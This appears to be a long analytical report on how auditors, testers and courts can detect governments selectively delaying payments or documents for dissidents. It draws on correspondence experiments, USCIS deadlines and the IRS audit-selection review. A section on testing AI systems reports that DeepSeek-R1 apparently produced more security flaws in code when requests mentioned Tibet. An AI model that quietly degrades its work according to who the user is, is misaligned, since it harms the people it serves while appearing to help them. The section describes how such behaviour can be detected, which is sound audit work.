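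Boxer and colleagues tested the scan on 100 partly artificial datasets for each experiment. They kept the traits of real defendants, invented the outcomes and added a bias against a random subgroup. They measured the overlap between this subgroup and the one the scan found by dividing the number of people in both by the number in either. All four versions of the scan matched the biased subgroup more closely than two existing tools, GerryFair and Multiaccuracy Boost, did. One version recovered the subgroup perfectly when the bias was strong enough, but only for one of the two kinds of bias they tried. Accuracy generally fell when more attributes defined the subgroup.

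They also scanned real data on COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 42 percent of Black defendants as high-risk, compared with 20 percent of others. The scan picked out Black men, at 44 percent compared with 19 percent for everyone else, which added only a little to the known racial gap. A less obvious result was that older men with up to five earlier offences reoffended less often than younger men with similar records and risk scores, even though the ratings were about equally accurate for older and younger defendants overall.

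A subset scan cannot detect the delay of dissidents if dissent is unrelated to every recorded trait. If dissidents are spread evenly across districts, ages and occupations, their delay slows every subgroup equally, so no combination of traits stands out. Boxer and colleagues also warn that real bias may affect groups that recorded traits describe poorly, a case their simulations did not test.

### Reviewing the longest waits

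An auditor who can't find the targets with a formula can still read the files of the people who have waited longest. Suppose all 100 targets are among the 1,000 people with the longest waits. They make up 10 percent of that group, compared with 0.01 percent of all recipients. A random sample of 30 files from the group has a 96 percent chance of including at least one target. The auditor would need a random sample of about 32,000 files from all recipients to have the same chance.

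The ranking should include pending cases, ranked by how long they have been open, and people whom the office removed from the list before paying them. For each sampled case, the auditor asks the allocator why the case took so long and checks the answer against dated documents. An office that is punishing dissidents will give some other reason, so she should also ask for similar cases in which the same problem arose. If the office says a missing form held up a payment for 90 days, but it usually resolves missing forms in a week, it has not explained the delay.

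An independent reviewer should then invite the sampled people to say what happened and why they think it did, without asking about their politics. Some may mention that they organised a strike or criticised a minister, and several such accounts could reveal a target group that nobody had suspected. The reviewer should keep these accounts from the office, because together they could be used as a list of dissidents.

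People who believe that the office is punishing them may be more willing to talk, so the reviewer should also invite a random sample of people who were paid promptly. If 10 of 100 people with long waits mention political activity, but only 1 of 100 who were paid promptly does, the difference is worth investigating. It still doesn't prove targeting, because activists may have more complicated claims.

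The thousandfold gain depends on the targets being among the longest waits. If 14 percent of a million payments take more than 30 days, as in the Indian data, a sample of 30 from those long waits would include at least one of 100 dissidents about 2 percent of the time. The auditor could improve those odds by ranking payments on how much longer they took than others from the same bank, batch and type of claim.

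If auditors always read the files of people who have waited more than 60 days, an allocator with access to that rule can also avoid review by paying dissidents on day 59. Auditors should therefore keep the cutoff secret or change it unpredictably, and read some files of people who have waited less time.

### Fraud checks and false alarms

Most very long waits will probably have an innocent explanation, such as a wrong account number, a missing document or a fraud check. Fraud checks are the hardest to assess, because they can be a good reason to hold a payment or an excuse for delaying it. A reviewer should find out what triggered the check, when it began and what anybody did afterwards. If an official flagged a claim and then did nothing for 80 days, the check explains very little of the wait.

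The results of the checks can also be evidence. Suppose 30 percent of an office's fraud checks normally find fraud, and the reviewer finds ten dissidents whose payments the office held for such checks. If the office had grounds as strong for checking them as for checking other people, there would be only about a 3 percent chance that it cleared all ten. Clearing all ten would therefore suggest that the office checks dissidents on weaker grounds. The comparison is fair only if the office finished the checks and the ten did not come forward because they had been cleared.

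When targeting is rare, a larger share of the flagged offices are false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 offices are delaying payments to dissidents, and auditors use a test that detects 80 percent of those offices and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. The test would flag 8 guilty offices and about 50 innocent ones, so about 86 percent of the flagged offices would be innocent. Accusing all the flagged offices would harm honest staff and make other offices less willing to share their data. Ordering them to release every delayed payment would also send money to some fraudsters.

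A statistical alarm should therefore lead to a review of files before anybody makes an accusation. At two hours a file, reading 30 of the files with the longest waits takes 60 hours, while reading all 1,000 takes 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's work. The reviewer could start with the 30 and continue only if the office can't explain several of the delays.

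## Can test applications reveal the delay?

A reviewer who reads the files of the people who waited longest still has to rule out an innocent reason for each wait. A tester knows what is in a test application because she wrote it. A paired test uses two applications that differ only in the trait under study, such as membership of an opposition party. If offices treat the two versions differently often enough, the trait is the likely reason. Researchers have run many such tests on public offices, but most measured whether an office answers a question rather than how long it takes to pay a claim.

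### How a paired test works

Suppose a tester suspects that benefit offices neglect members of an opposition party. She writes an email asking which documents a claim needs and prepares two versions, one signed by the treasurer of the party's local branch and the other by the treasurer of a gardening club. Everything else stays the same, including the wording and the time of day. For each office, she tosses a coin to decide which version to send or, if she is sending both, which goes first.

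Both versions contain the same question, whereas dissidents' real claims may be more complicated than other people's. The coin toss that decides the signature doesn't depend on how busy or careful an office is. Any gap larger than chance would produce must therefore come from the signature.

The tester can calculate how many emails she needs. If offices answer a share *p*₁ of the gardeners and a share *p*₂ of the party members, a test with 80 percent power needs this many emails of each version:

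*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If offices answer 70 percent of the gardeners and 65 percent of the party members, *n*, the number of emails needed for each version, is 7.85 × 0.4375/0.0025, or about 1,370. That makes about 2,750 emails in all. If the gap is 11 points instead of 5, the test needs about 290 emails of each version, or 590 in all.

Sending both versions to every office can greatly reduce the number of emails needed, because many offices answer either everybody or nobody. Suppose 60 percent of offices answer both emails, 25 percent answer neither, 10 percent answer only the gardener and 5 percent answer only the party member. The reply rates are again 70 and 65 percent, but only the 15 percent of offices that answered just one of the two emails provide information about the gap. The tester now needs 7.85 × (0.15 − 0.0025)/0.0025, or about 460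 offices and 920 emails. But an office may find it odd to get the same question twice in a month.

### Names, accents and replies

For *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (2015), Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos emailed 19,079 American school districts, libraries, sheriffs, county clerks, county treasurers and job centres in the spring of 2015. The emails asked simple questions, such as what the opening hours were or which documents were needed to enrol a child in school. Half used the name Jake Mueller or Greg Walsh, and half used DeShawn Jackson or Tyrone Washington. The researchers assigned the names at random within each state and type of service, so that libraries in Texas, for example, got similar numbers of each.

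Offices answered 71.67 percent of the emails with white-sounding names and 67.96 percent of those with black-sounding names. The 3.7-point gap is small but more than five standard errors from zero. With so many emails, the test would usually have detected a gap of just 1.9 points.

A name can suggest income as well as race, so an official might neglect Tyrone Washington because he seems poor. To test this, the researchers wrote to the same offices again six weeks later, this time as an estate agent. They randomly assigned the sender's race again, so about half of the offices received messages from a sender of each race across the two rounds. The gap within the same office was still 3.2 points. Giulietti and colleagues conclude that hostility to black people explains the gap better than assumptions about their income. A test for political delay would face a similar problem, because a party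 official's signature may also suggest someone who complains a lot or talks to journalists.

In an earlier experiment, four graduate students at Harvard emailed more than 7,000 local election officials in 48 states, according to a summary by EVIC, an elections research centre at Reed College. Some emails asked what the sender had to do to vote, given the news about voter identification laws, and others asked whether people must vote in the primary to take part in the general election. Officials replied less often to emails signed Jose Martinez or Luis Rodriguez than to those signed Jake Mueller or Greg Walsh, and their replies to the Latino names were less informative. In a later repeat, the reply rate for Arab or Muslim names was 11 percentage points lower. Fewer than 600 emails would have been enough to detect that gap if about 70 percent of the other emails had been answered.

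These gaps don't appear everywhere. Einstein and Glick (2015), in *Does Race Affect Access to Government Services?*, sent questions about applying for public housing to 1,017 housing authorities and found equal reply rates for black and white names. They found limited evidence that officials answered Hispanic applicants less often. The difference in tone was much clearer, as officials who replied were about 20 percentage points less likely to greet Hispanic applicants by name. The results may differ from those for voting because voting is inherently political and housing less so, but the authors also mention fair housing laws and staff professionalism.

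The test closest to benefit delivery took place in Colombia. Slough (2022), in *Squeaky Wheels and Inequality in Bureaucratic Service Provision*, hired twelve actresses to telephone town halls about two national welfare programmes. One programme pays poor families whose children attend school and health checks. The other, SISBÉN, scores households' assets, and the score determines who can apply for at least 24 other programmes. The actresses made 1,836 calls, and officials answered 1,194.

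Each actress played both lower-class and lower-middle-class callers, changing her vocabulary and the way she addressed officials. Every town hall got equal numbers of both types of call, in random order over about four weeks. The lower-class callers got some useful information half the time, and the lower-middle-class callers got it 8.1 percentage points more often. Officials told about 10 percent of the lower-class callers simply to come to the town hall, without saying what to bring, compared with between 6 and 7 percent of the lower-middle-class callers. The study did not measure any resulting delay, but a claimant who arrives without the right papers has to make another trip, so poor information on the telephone can delay a claim even if the office later handles it promptly.

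Slough argues that officials work harder for people they expect to complain to a politician. The gap between the classes disappeared where politicians were unlikely to check on officials' work, which suggests that officials' own prejudice was not the main cause. Complaining might not protect a dissident, however, because the official has nothing to fear from a complaint if the politician who would receive it also ordered the delay.

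### Senders with a political affiliation

For his dissertation, *Do Street-level Bureaucrats Discriminate Based on Political Ideology?*, Olsen (2023) emailed 548 public housing authorities about applying for help and 454 city parks departments about a permit for an event. All of them were in counties where at least 60 percent of voters had chosen the same party in the 2020 presidential election. The sender was presented as an events coordinator for one of three invented groups: the Pro-Life Alliance, the Pro-Choice Alliance, or simply the Alliance.

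In Republican counties, the odds that a housing authority answered were 2.4 times as high for the anti-abortion sender as for the pro-choice one, which corresponds to reply rates of roughly 55 and 33 percent. In Democratic counties, the pro-choice sender got more replies than the neutral one, but the difference between the pro-choice and anti-abortion senders could easily have been due to chance. The parks departments showed no consistent pattern. In Democratic counties, they were, if anything, less likely to answer the pro-choice sender than the neutral one.

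The neutral emails are a weak baseline. When Olsen showed the three versions to people online, about half of those who saw the neutral one thought its sender was a liberal. Housing authorities also answered the neutral emails least often overall, perhaps because "the Alliance" sounds like a strange organisation. Comparing the two political senders directly avoids this problem.

Many recipients may also have missed the signal. Only 57 percent of people who saw the anti-abortion version online judged its sender to be conservative, even though they had to look at the email for at least 15 seconds. If the same share of officials noticed, a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 6, and the test would need three times as many emails to detect it.

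The dissertation's stated power of practically 100 percent for gaps of 4 or 5 points is far too high. With about 150 emails of each version, the parks test had roughly an 11 percent chance of detecting a 4-point gap. The housing test had about a 17 percent chance of detecting a 5-point gap. Housing authorities in Republican counties received fewer than 90 emails of each version, so a gap had to be around 14 points or more to be statistically significant. A real gap of 5 points could therefore have reached significance only if the measured gap was about three times as large. The housing result is some evidence of political bias, but its size is probably exaggerated.

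Unlike most of these experiments, this one measured reply time in hours. Excluding weekends, parks departments took 10.5 hours on average to reply and housing authorities took 16. Neither group answered any of the three senders significantly faster or slower than the others. But both tests would have missed an extra delay of three or four hours. Judging by the standard errors, replies to a political sender would have had to take about two and a half times as long as replies to the neutral sender for the parks test to detect the difference reliably, and more than four times as long for the housing test.

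The reply times also cover only the offices that replied within two weeks, and two thirds of the housing authorities did not. If some of those authorities were delaying a reply because they disliked the sender, the comparison leaves out the longest delays.

Another experiment tested whether political money buys better access. In May 2019, researchers asked 1,392 municipalities in five large American states for every email that a council member had received in the past week. The sender claimed to be either a frequent voter or a frequent political donor. Donors got replies about 1 percentage point less often and waited 0.6 days longer, but chance could easily explain both differences. The test would usually have missed an advantage of less than about 7 percentage points, so it doesn't rule out a small favour to donors.

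Half of the requests also cited the state's records law, gave a deadline and mentioned a lawyer. Their reply rate was 9 percentage points higher and their average wait was 2.1 days shorter, but the researchers had counted every missing reply as a wait of 30 days. Without the legal wording, about 40 percent of requests got a reply and the average wait was 19.4 days, so the actual replies took only about 3.4 days on average. The same calculation for requests with the legal wording gives 4.0 days. The legal wording therefore brought more replies, but apparently not faster ones. Plotting the share of requests still unanswered each day would have shown the two effects separately.

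| Experiment | What differed | Gap found | How it treated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election officials | Latino or other names | Fewer and less informative replies to Latino names | Compared whether a reply came |
| Repeat of that experiment | Arab or Muslim names | 11 points | Compared whether a reply came |
| Giulietti and colleagues | Black or white names | 3.7 points | Recorded reply time as a secondary outcome |
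| Einstein and Glick | Black, white or Hispanic names | None between black and white names | Recorded whether a reply came within 24 hours, according to Olsen |
| Slough | Social class, region and migration | 8.1 points in useful information, by class | Did not measure it |
| Olsen, housing | Political group in the signature | About 20 points in Republican counties | Measured hours and found no gap |
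| Olsen, parks | Political group in the signature | No consistent gap | Measured hours and found no gap |
| Records requests | Donor or voter | None found | Measured days, with 30 for no reply |

### From the enquiry desk to the payment queue

Nearly all of these tests cover only enquiries about a service. Giulietti and colleagues acknowledge that withholding information about a service is different from denying the service. They argue that information still matters, and cite a study in which a second notice led 22 percent of people who had ignored the first to claim a tax credit. They also think it implausible that a librarian who ignores emails from black people treats them equally well in every other way.

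That argument works for a prejudiced official but less well for deliberate delay, which may happen in a back office that never answers enquiries. The IRS held up conservative groups after they had applied for tax-exempt status. Someone who emailed to ask for the form would probably have received it promptly, whatever the name of the group. Similarly, an email asking USCIS how to apply for citizenship would not have revealed anything about CARRP.

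The experiments also spread their requests over hundreds or thousands of offices, with only one or two emails to each. They can show that offices on average treat two groups differently, but not that any particular office does. A national benefit programme may have a single allocator. To detect a 5-percentage-point gap in its reply rates, a tester would have to send it some 2,750 nearly identical questions.

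If a tester could get applications into the payment queue and measure the time to receipt, she would need perhaps fifteen, rather than the thousands she would need if she counted replies. In the example programme, about seven applications of each version would reveal a 3-day delay. In a programme where waits have a standard deviation of 20 days, the same number would reveal a 30-day delay.

An invented person can't normally enter the queue, because most programmes check an identity number, an address or a bank account before they accept a claim. A false claim for money is also usually fraud. Even if an overseer with legal authority created valid identities, they would have no political history. An official in Venezuela who typed one of their identity numbers into Maisanta, the program that listed petition signers, would have found no signature. If the allocator works from a list of known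 critics, the invented claimant isn't on it, and the office pays her on time.

A test application works best when the allocator reacts to something it sees in the application itself. In principle, a tester could have caught the IRS by varying a group's name, or the FEMA crew by varying the sign outside a house. But she would have had to suspect the practice in advance and, in the crew's case, test the right street within a few days.

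Real volunteers have identities and histories, but a tester can randomly choose only which of them reveal that they are dissidents. Suppose 40 members of a union are about to claim a benefit. Twenty of them, chosen at random, attach a supporting letter from the union, and the other 20 attach a similar letter from an employer. This test would usually detect a delay of 1.8 days in the example programme, and one of about 18 days in the programme with more varied waits.

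The test would show whether the letter causes a delay. If the office already knows that all 40 are union members, it may delay both groups equally, and the test would find no gap. Comparing members with non-members could reveal that delay, as when volunteers track their own deliveries, but that comparison again depends on whether their claims are alike.

The main risk to volunteers is reprisal. If the suspicion is right, the office will punish the 20 people chosen by the coin toss, some of whom may depend on the money for rent. The organiser should at least have funds to replace a late payment, and should explain that she can't protect anyone from other consequences, such as dismissal. In a country where people have lost their jobs for signing a petition, it is hard to justify asking anyone to take part.

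Tests with invented senders impose less of a burden, and it falls mostly on the officials who answer them. Slough calculated that the answered calls in Colombia took under 200 hours of staff time, worth at most 2,644 dollars. Three national agencies that oversaw the programmes or their staff advised on the questions and the correct answers, but she ran the calls independently. Someone who suspects the national government itself would not have this kind of help.

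An allocator that recognises a test can treat it better than a real claim, so a clean result is weaker evidence than a gap.

### Changing one name in a request to an AI system

Some of these difficulties disappear when the allocator is an AI system that a tester can query directly. She can send the same request a thousand times without using staff time, and she can collect a large sample from a single system. In the simplest test, she changes only the group named in the request. For example, she might ask a system to draft a complaint about a late pension for a member of a gardening club, and then the same complaint for a member of a banned union.

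The same request can produce a different answer each time, so the tester has to repeat both versions of the request and compare the rates of good and bad answers. Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which version produced them. The comparison group should be about as specific as the sensitive one, because if one request names a union and the other names nobody, the extra detail alone might change the answer. Refusals need a separate count, since a comparison of completed answers would leave them out.

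In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported a test of this kind on DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model wrote code with security flaws about 19 percent of the time when the request contained no politically sensitive reference, and 27.2 percent of the time when the request said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The formula for reply rates gives a sample of about 410 requests of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that large.

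The report covers the quality of code but not whether anyone waited longer for it. CrowdStrike sells security products, which gives it an interest in alarming findings, so a repeat by researchers without that interest would be more convincing. They should choose the groups before they start, because a tester who tries a hundred names and reports the one with the largest gap will usually overstate that gap.

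An auditor testing for delay would have to measure it directly. If a benefit office uses an AI system to decide which claims its staff handle first, she could enter one claim twice, change only the claimant's employer from a school to a union, and compare the two places in the queue. If the system always ranks an identical claim in the same place, a difference between the two places is enough to show that the employer matters. She would need to run the version that the office uses, with the same records attached, because a copy without the claimant's file can't react to anything in it.

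## Which records and deadlines make selective delay easier to prove?

Most of the tests described so far need a group of people, because one long wait could be an accident. Someone with a legal deadline can show that an office broke the rule with only two dates from her own case. If the office owed her a decision by 1 June and had not made one by 2 June, it was late, however long other people waited. The missed deadline doesn't prove that anyone singled her out, but she can demand her money or her passport without proving that, which helps a dissident who has no access to the office's data.

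### A deadline for each person

USCIS has a deadline of this kind for citizenship applications. If USCIS hasn't decided within 120 days after the interview, the applicant can go to court. Under the statute, reproduced in TRAC's *Hearings on denials of applications for naturalization*, the judge can then decide the application or send it back to USCIS with instructions. In one such case, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted a matching regulation that requires USCIS to decide at the interview or within those 120 days.

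In *Nagem v. United States*, USCIS interviewed Nagem, an applicant in Dallas, in April 2005 and informed him of this right on the form with his results. He was still waiting in November 2006, when the Dallas office announced that it was processing applications received in April 2006, a year after his interview. Nagem could therefore show, without seeing anyone else's file, that USCIS had missed its deadline and was handling much newer applications.

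A duty to decide within a "reasonable time" is much harder to enforce than a fixed deadline. In the lawsuit over CARRP, the security-vetting programme, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington quoted an earlier judgment: "The duty to act is no duty at all if the deadline is eternity." But it declined to rule that the delays were unreasonable for the whole class of applicants, because whether a delay is unreasonable depends on the circumstances of each application.

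An office can avoid a deadline if it controls when the deadline starts to run. USCIS guidance encouraged officers to finish their vetting before the naturalization interview, which starts a 120-day deadline for a decision, and a training slide warned them to be "careful of starting a clock on the adjudication". The longest part of the wait then came before the 120 days began. According to the Immigration Policy Center's *Naturalization Adjudication Delays*, many people waiting at that stage ask a court for mandamus, an order to an official to perform a duty, but they can't cite a fixed time limit. A better deadline would run from the day the office receives the claim to the day the person has the money or document.

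A government can also avoid a deadline by exempting some cases from it. China's 15-day limit for passports applied only in areas with the fast procedure. Human Rights Watch's *One Passport, Two Systems* reports that 36 of 339 prefecture-level areas still lacked the fast procedure in October 2014, and all but one of the 36 had a substantial Tibetan or Muslim population. Governments should have to publish such exemptions, because a list like this one is strong evidence of who is waiting.

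The main objection to hard deadlines is that officials may refuse any claim they haven't finished checking. US appeals courts have partly dealt with this for citizenship applications. In *Bustamante v. Napolitano* (2009), USCIS refused an application after the applicant had sued, and the Second Circuit held that only the district court could decide the application once the suit was filed. The Fourth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in *Etape v. Chertoff* (2007). USCIS could still refuse somebody on day 119, before the applicant could sue. That person would at least have written reasons and a right to appeal, but might be worse off than someone who waited another month and was approved.

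Real security checks also take time, and a judge may have no better information than the office. In July 2023, an applicant sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire because USCIS had not decided his application after his interview. USCIS conceded that it had not finished its review and asked the judge to send the application back. Sending an application back does little for the applicant unless the judge also sets a deadline for the decision.

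A reasonable compromise is to require either a decision or a dated explanation by the deadline. The explanation should name the unfinished step and give a new date, and the applicant should be able to challenge it.

### Paying when the deadline passes

For some benefits, the office could pay automatically at the deadline and finish its checks afterwards. Suppose the example programme still has 5,000 payments of 200 dollars on hold when the deadline passes, and 30 percent of them are fraudulent. Automatic payment would get the money to 3,500 entitled people on time and send 300,000 dollars to fraudsters. If the office later recovered half of that, the loss would be 150,000 dollars, or about 43 dollars for each entitled person. If 90 percent were fraudulent and the office again recovered half, the loss would be 900 dollars for each entitled person, which few governments would accept.

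Automatic payment is most feasible for a regular benefit paid to a bank account the office has used before, because the sums are small and the office can deduct a mistaken payment from later ones. It is riskier for a large single grant or a new account, which an identity thief could empty within a day. Automatic approval would not work for citizenship, which a government can't easily take back. For an expiring work permit, the office could extend the old permit until it decides on the new one.

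A hostile office could respond by using the later review to demand repayment mainly from dissidents. Auditors would then need to compare repayment demands as they compare delays. But people can usually appeal a repayment demand, as they can a refusal.

### Approval for long holds

An office can also require staff to record a reason for every hold and to get approval from more senior people as the wait grows. USCIS has a similar rule for holding an application in "abeyance", which it may do if an investigation bears on the applicant's eligibility and telling the applicant about it would harm the investigation. If the investigation lasts more than a year, USCIS must decide whether to continue the hold, and must review that decision every six months.

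Internal guidance also requires a supervisor to approve the hold at the start, a regional director to approve it beyond one year, and two headquarters directorates to agree to it beyond 18 months. Despite these requirements, more than a thousand people in the CARRP lawsuit had waited over three years.

The rule failed to prevent those waits mainly because it covered only formal abeyance. An officer could leave an application in vetting without putting it in abeyance, and the court found no similar controls for such cases. In its guidance, USCIS told officers to contact a local counterterrorism task force if another agency had not replied within ten business days, but did not say how long to wait for the task force. For another kind of request, officers had to wait at least 30 days before asking about progress, and USCIS set no maximum wait for an answer.

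Under CARRP, officers also needed senior approval to grant an application with an unresolved security concern, but they could leave the same application open without asking anyone. This requirement was misplaced because it gave officers who wanted to avoid trouble a good reason to do nothing. For people on the terrorist watchlist, approval had to come from the director or deputy director of USCIS. Between fiscal years 2013 and 2019, USCIS approved 25 of these applicants and refused 193.

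A better rule would apply to every application still open after a set time. If nobody enters a reason for the delay, the case should go automatically to a senior official. An entry such as "waiting for another agency" should include the dates of the request and the last reminder, so that a reviewer can check them against the other agency's records.

In the example programme, about 6,200 payments a month ordinarily take more than ten days. Recording the reasons, at two minutes each, would take about 200 hours a month, which is not much work for a programme of that size. A more serious objection is that the senior official may have ordered the delay. In that case, the official still has to sign for it every few months, which later gives investigators a name and a date.

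The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting Motion for Final Approval* (2026) approved a settlement that requires USCIS to rescind CARRP by early February 2027. The government also agreed not to appeal the ruling against the policy, according to a notice from the Northwest Immigrant Rights Project. But rescinding CARRP does not change the statute, so the 120-day period will still start only at the interview.

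### Telling people about a special procedure

People can't challenge a special procedure if they don't know they are in it. USCIS must normally show applicants unfavourable information before refusing them because of it, but this doesn't help people who are still waiting for a decision. The CARRP applicants argued that the Constitution entitled them to notice, but the court disagreed. It gave considerable weight to the government's interest in protecting investigations, and found that the applicants had not shown that anyone was wrongly refused.

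Notice can warn a suspect, who might destroy evidence or leave the country, but this is a weaker reason for secrecy when people already know that the authorities are interested in them. FBI agents had questioned Noah Abraham, one of the named applicants, at his home for nearly six hours in 2013, so a letter from USCIS about extra checks would probably not have surprised him. USCIS also eventually approved about 82 percent of the citizenship applicants it put through CARRP between 2013 and 2019, so the secrecy mostly affected people whom it later accepted.

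An office can reduce the risk of alerting a suspect by writing to everyone whose case passes a certain age, whatever the reason for the delay. In September 2019, pending citizenship applications outside CARRP had been open for 371 days on average. A letter sent after one year would have gone to many ordinary applicants too, so a suspect could not have inferred much from it. The letter could give the date by which a senior official must review the case and explain how to complain.

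A more recent case suggests that people can challenge a policy much faster when they know about it. In June 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island (2026) struck down four USCIS policies as contrary to law and poorly reasoned. *Stuck Waiting*, an article by the law firm MyAttorneyUSA, reports that the policies had put applications from nationals of 39 countries on hold and that the judge found the stated security reason to be a pretext. The case was opened and decided in the same year, whereas CARRP began in 2008 and first lost in court in 2025.

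The two cases differ in other ways, and the later one isn't over. Manifest Law's *District Court Vacates USCIS Policies* (2026) reports that USCIS said it would follow the ruling but appealed it the same day.

### Dates the office can't rewrite

A missed deadline is easier to prove when someone outside the office also records the dates. If the office alone records when a claim arrived and when it paid, it can make a 60-day wait look like 10 days by changing either date. The claimant's bank also records when the money arrived, and researchers in India used such records to find delays that the official system left out. For a passport or permit, a postal tracking record can serve the same purpose.

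The start date is harder to establish independently. The office should give the claimant a dated, numbered receipt as soon as she hands in a claim, even if some papers are missing. Otherwise, the office can keep finding something wrong with the claim and never accept it, so the time limit never starts to run. Bank records and receipts have weaknesses too, since the government may own the bank and a claimant can lose or forge a receipt. But when these records exist, an office that wants to falsify a date has to make several records match.

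A tamper-evident log makes later changes to its entries obvious. It usually uses a hash chain, in which each entry gets a code calculated from that entry and the code before it. In a toy version, the office takes the previous code (or 1 for the first entry), multiplies it by 3, adds the day in March the claim arrived, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder as the new code.

| Claim | True date | Code | Altered date | Code after the change |
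|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 March | 3 × 1 + 4 = 7 | 4 March | 7 |
| Second | 5 March | 3 × 7 + 5 = 26 | 25 March | 3 × 7 + 25 = 46 |
| Third | 8 March | 3 × 26 + 8 = 86 | 8 March | 3 × 46 + 8 = 146, remainder 49 |

The office publishes the last code, 86, at the end of the month. If it later changes the second claim's date from 5 to 25 March to hide a 20-day delay, anyone who recalculates the chain will get 49 instead of 86. This toy version is easy to cheat, because changing the second date to 6 March and the third to 5 March gives 86 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second set of entries with the same code.

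The code has to be published somewhere the office can't alter it. In 1995 the American company Surety began printing a weekly code in the *New York Times* that summarised the digital documents its customers had time-stamped. To forge an old document, someone would have had to replace copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when made. The office could leave out a dissident's claim or enter it a month late. To prevent this, it should print each entry's code on the claimant's receipt, so that she can later check that her claim is in the log under the right date.

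### Checking a random selection

An office may say that it chose people at random for extra checks. Statistics can't show whether that is true of one or two people, but an investigator with the right records can check by running the selection again.

The US tax inspector general did this after the press reported in July 2022 that the IRS had audited James Comey, the former FBI director, and Andrew McCabe, his former deputy. Both had come into conflict with President Trump. The IRS had audited them under its National Research Program, which examines a few thousand randomly chosen tax returns in detail to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. According to the Press Herald, the audits covered Comey's 2017 return and McCabe's 2019 return. Accounting Today's *Comey and McCabe weren't targeted for tax audits, TIGTA finds* reports that the IRS chose Comey's return in 2019 and McCabe's in 2021.

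How unlikely two such selections are depends on how many other people's selection would have seemed equally suspicious, and nobody can say what that number is. In the income groups with the highest audit rates, the final samples included about 1 return in 400 for 2017 and 1 in 550 for 2019. If 100 well-known critics of the president were all in those groups, at least two of their 200 returns for the two years would be selected by chance about 7 percent of the time. With 20 critics, it would happen about 0.35 percent of the time.

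TIGTA's *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022) explains how the IRS selected the tax returns. The IRS divided them into 88 groups, mainly by income and type of income, and set an audit rate for each. Before the filing season, staff chose a seed, a number that determines which series of random-looking numbers a computer program produces. The program generated 200 million numbers between 0 and 1 and assigned them to returns in order of taxpayer number. It selected a return if the assigned number was at or below the group's audit rate, which was 0.0072 in one group.

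The same seed always produces the same numbers, so the selection can be repeated. A contractor who had not worked on the original selection reran the original programs on the original returns and got the same weekly selections. TIGTA compared the files itself and confirmed that they matched. The contractor also read the main program line by line and found no taxpayer's number written into it, and a different seed selected different people. TIGTA concluded that the original samples were random.

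The check was good but incomplete. The contractor repeated the selection only up to April 2018 for the first year and July 2020 for the second, although the IRS had continued selecting returns until March 2019 and May 2021. The IRS had not kept the original file of random numbers. The contractor also found a programming error, unnoticed since 2010, that made the program reuse numbers it should have used only once. The selection was still random, but not quite the one the IRS had planned.

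The larger gap arose in a second stage, when the IRS cut the 2017 sample from 11,581 returns to 4,000 and the 2019 sample from 10,954 to 4,000 because it lacked the staff for so many audits. It used new seeds but did not document them beforehand. TIGTA watched an official rerun the programs and confirmed which seeds the IRS had used, but that could not show why someone had chosen them. An official who wanted to keep a particular return in the sample could have tried different seeds until one kept it. This would have taken only about three tries, since more than a third of the returns stayed in.

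TIGTA found no misconduct, but it could not rule out this kind of manipulation. It could only have kept someone in the sample who was already in the original selection, and at most it would have roughly tripled the chance of an audit. The IRS also continued auditing 862 people after dropping their 2017 returns from the sample, because it had already found problems with them.

Charles Rettig, the IRS commissioner, denied influencing any selection, and research officials said that no manager had told them to include specific people. TIGTA noted that he took office in October 2018, eight months after the selection of 2017 returns began. That timing is not evidence against his influence on the second stage, because the IRS made all the cuts between May 2019 and December 2020, while he was in charge.

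IRS research officials later suggested choosing seeds in front of outsiders. It would be even safer to publish a hash of the full list of returns first and then take the seed from a public lottery draw, so that nobody could adjust the list or the seed to fit the other. A benefit office that holds one claim in 100 for a random check could do the same and tell each claimant her number. If the rule selects numbers below 0.01, it could not have picked a claimant whose number was 0.4.

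### Reading the notes and keeping the data

Offices sometimes have evidence of selective delay in their files that nobody reads, as with the FEMA crew's notes about Trump signs. According to Government Executive, the inspector general recommended that supervisors check the quality of these records, and FEMA agreed.

Someone other than the crew's leader should read the notes, because in this case the leader gave the order. If all 555,374 sites without contact had a note that took ten seconds to read, reading them all would take over 1,500 hours. A random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 2 percent chance of including one of the 11 homes. A search for words such as "Trump", "flag" or "sign" would probably have found those homes in minutes. But once staff know about the search, they may stop writing down the reason.

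Inspectors also need the data to be available when they ask for it. FEMA's survey records became unsearchable because a contract lapsed. The DHS secretary had to approve any spending over $100,000, so the data could be lost without anyone ordering its deletion. A duty to preserve data should therefore cover the contract and the software as well as the files. It should also require a searchable copy outside the office's control as soon as an inspector asks.

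Such a duty needs a penalty for noncompliance. The DHS inspector general told Congress in March 2026 that department officials had refused him access to information in 11 cases. Keeping all records indefinitely would be dangerous, because free-text notes may record people's politics. An office could keep dates and reasons for holds for many years, but seal the notes and delete them sooner unless an investigation is open.

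When an AI system makes the selection, an investigator needs the exact version of the system, the data it used and any random seed. The IRS is testing AI to choose returns for the same research audits, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* reports that the IRS had not finished documenting several elements of the models. The 2022 review might therefore be harder to repeat for returns selected this way.

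The EU's AI Act will make delay easier to prove in some automated benefit systems once its rules for high-risk systems apply. Public bodies that use such systems to decide on benefits will have to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, and people will be able to ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. But someone whose claim is still pending has no decision to ask about. The median wait in the CARRP lawsuit was also much longer than six months, at 588 days. Unless another law requires longer storage, a claimant could still be waiting when the office deletes the record of why its system put the claim at the back of the queue.
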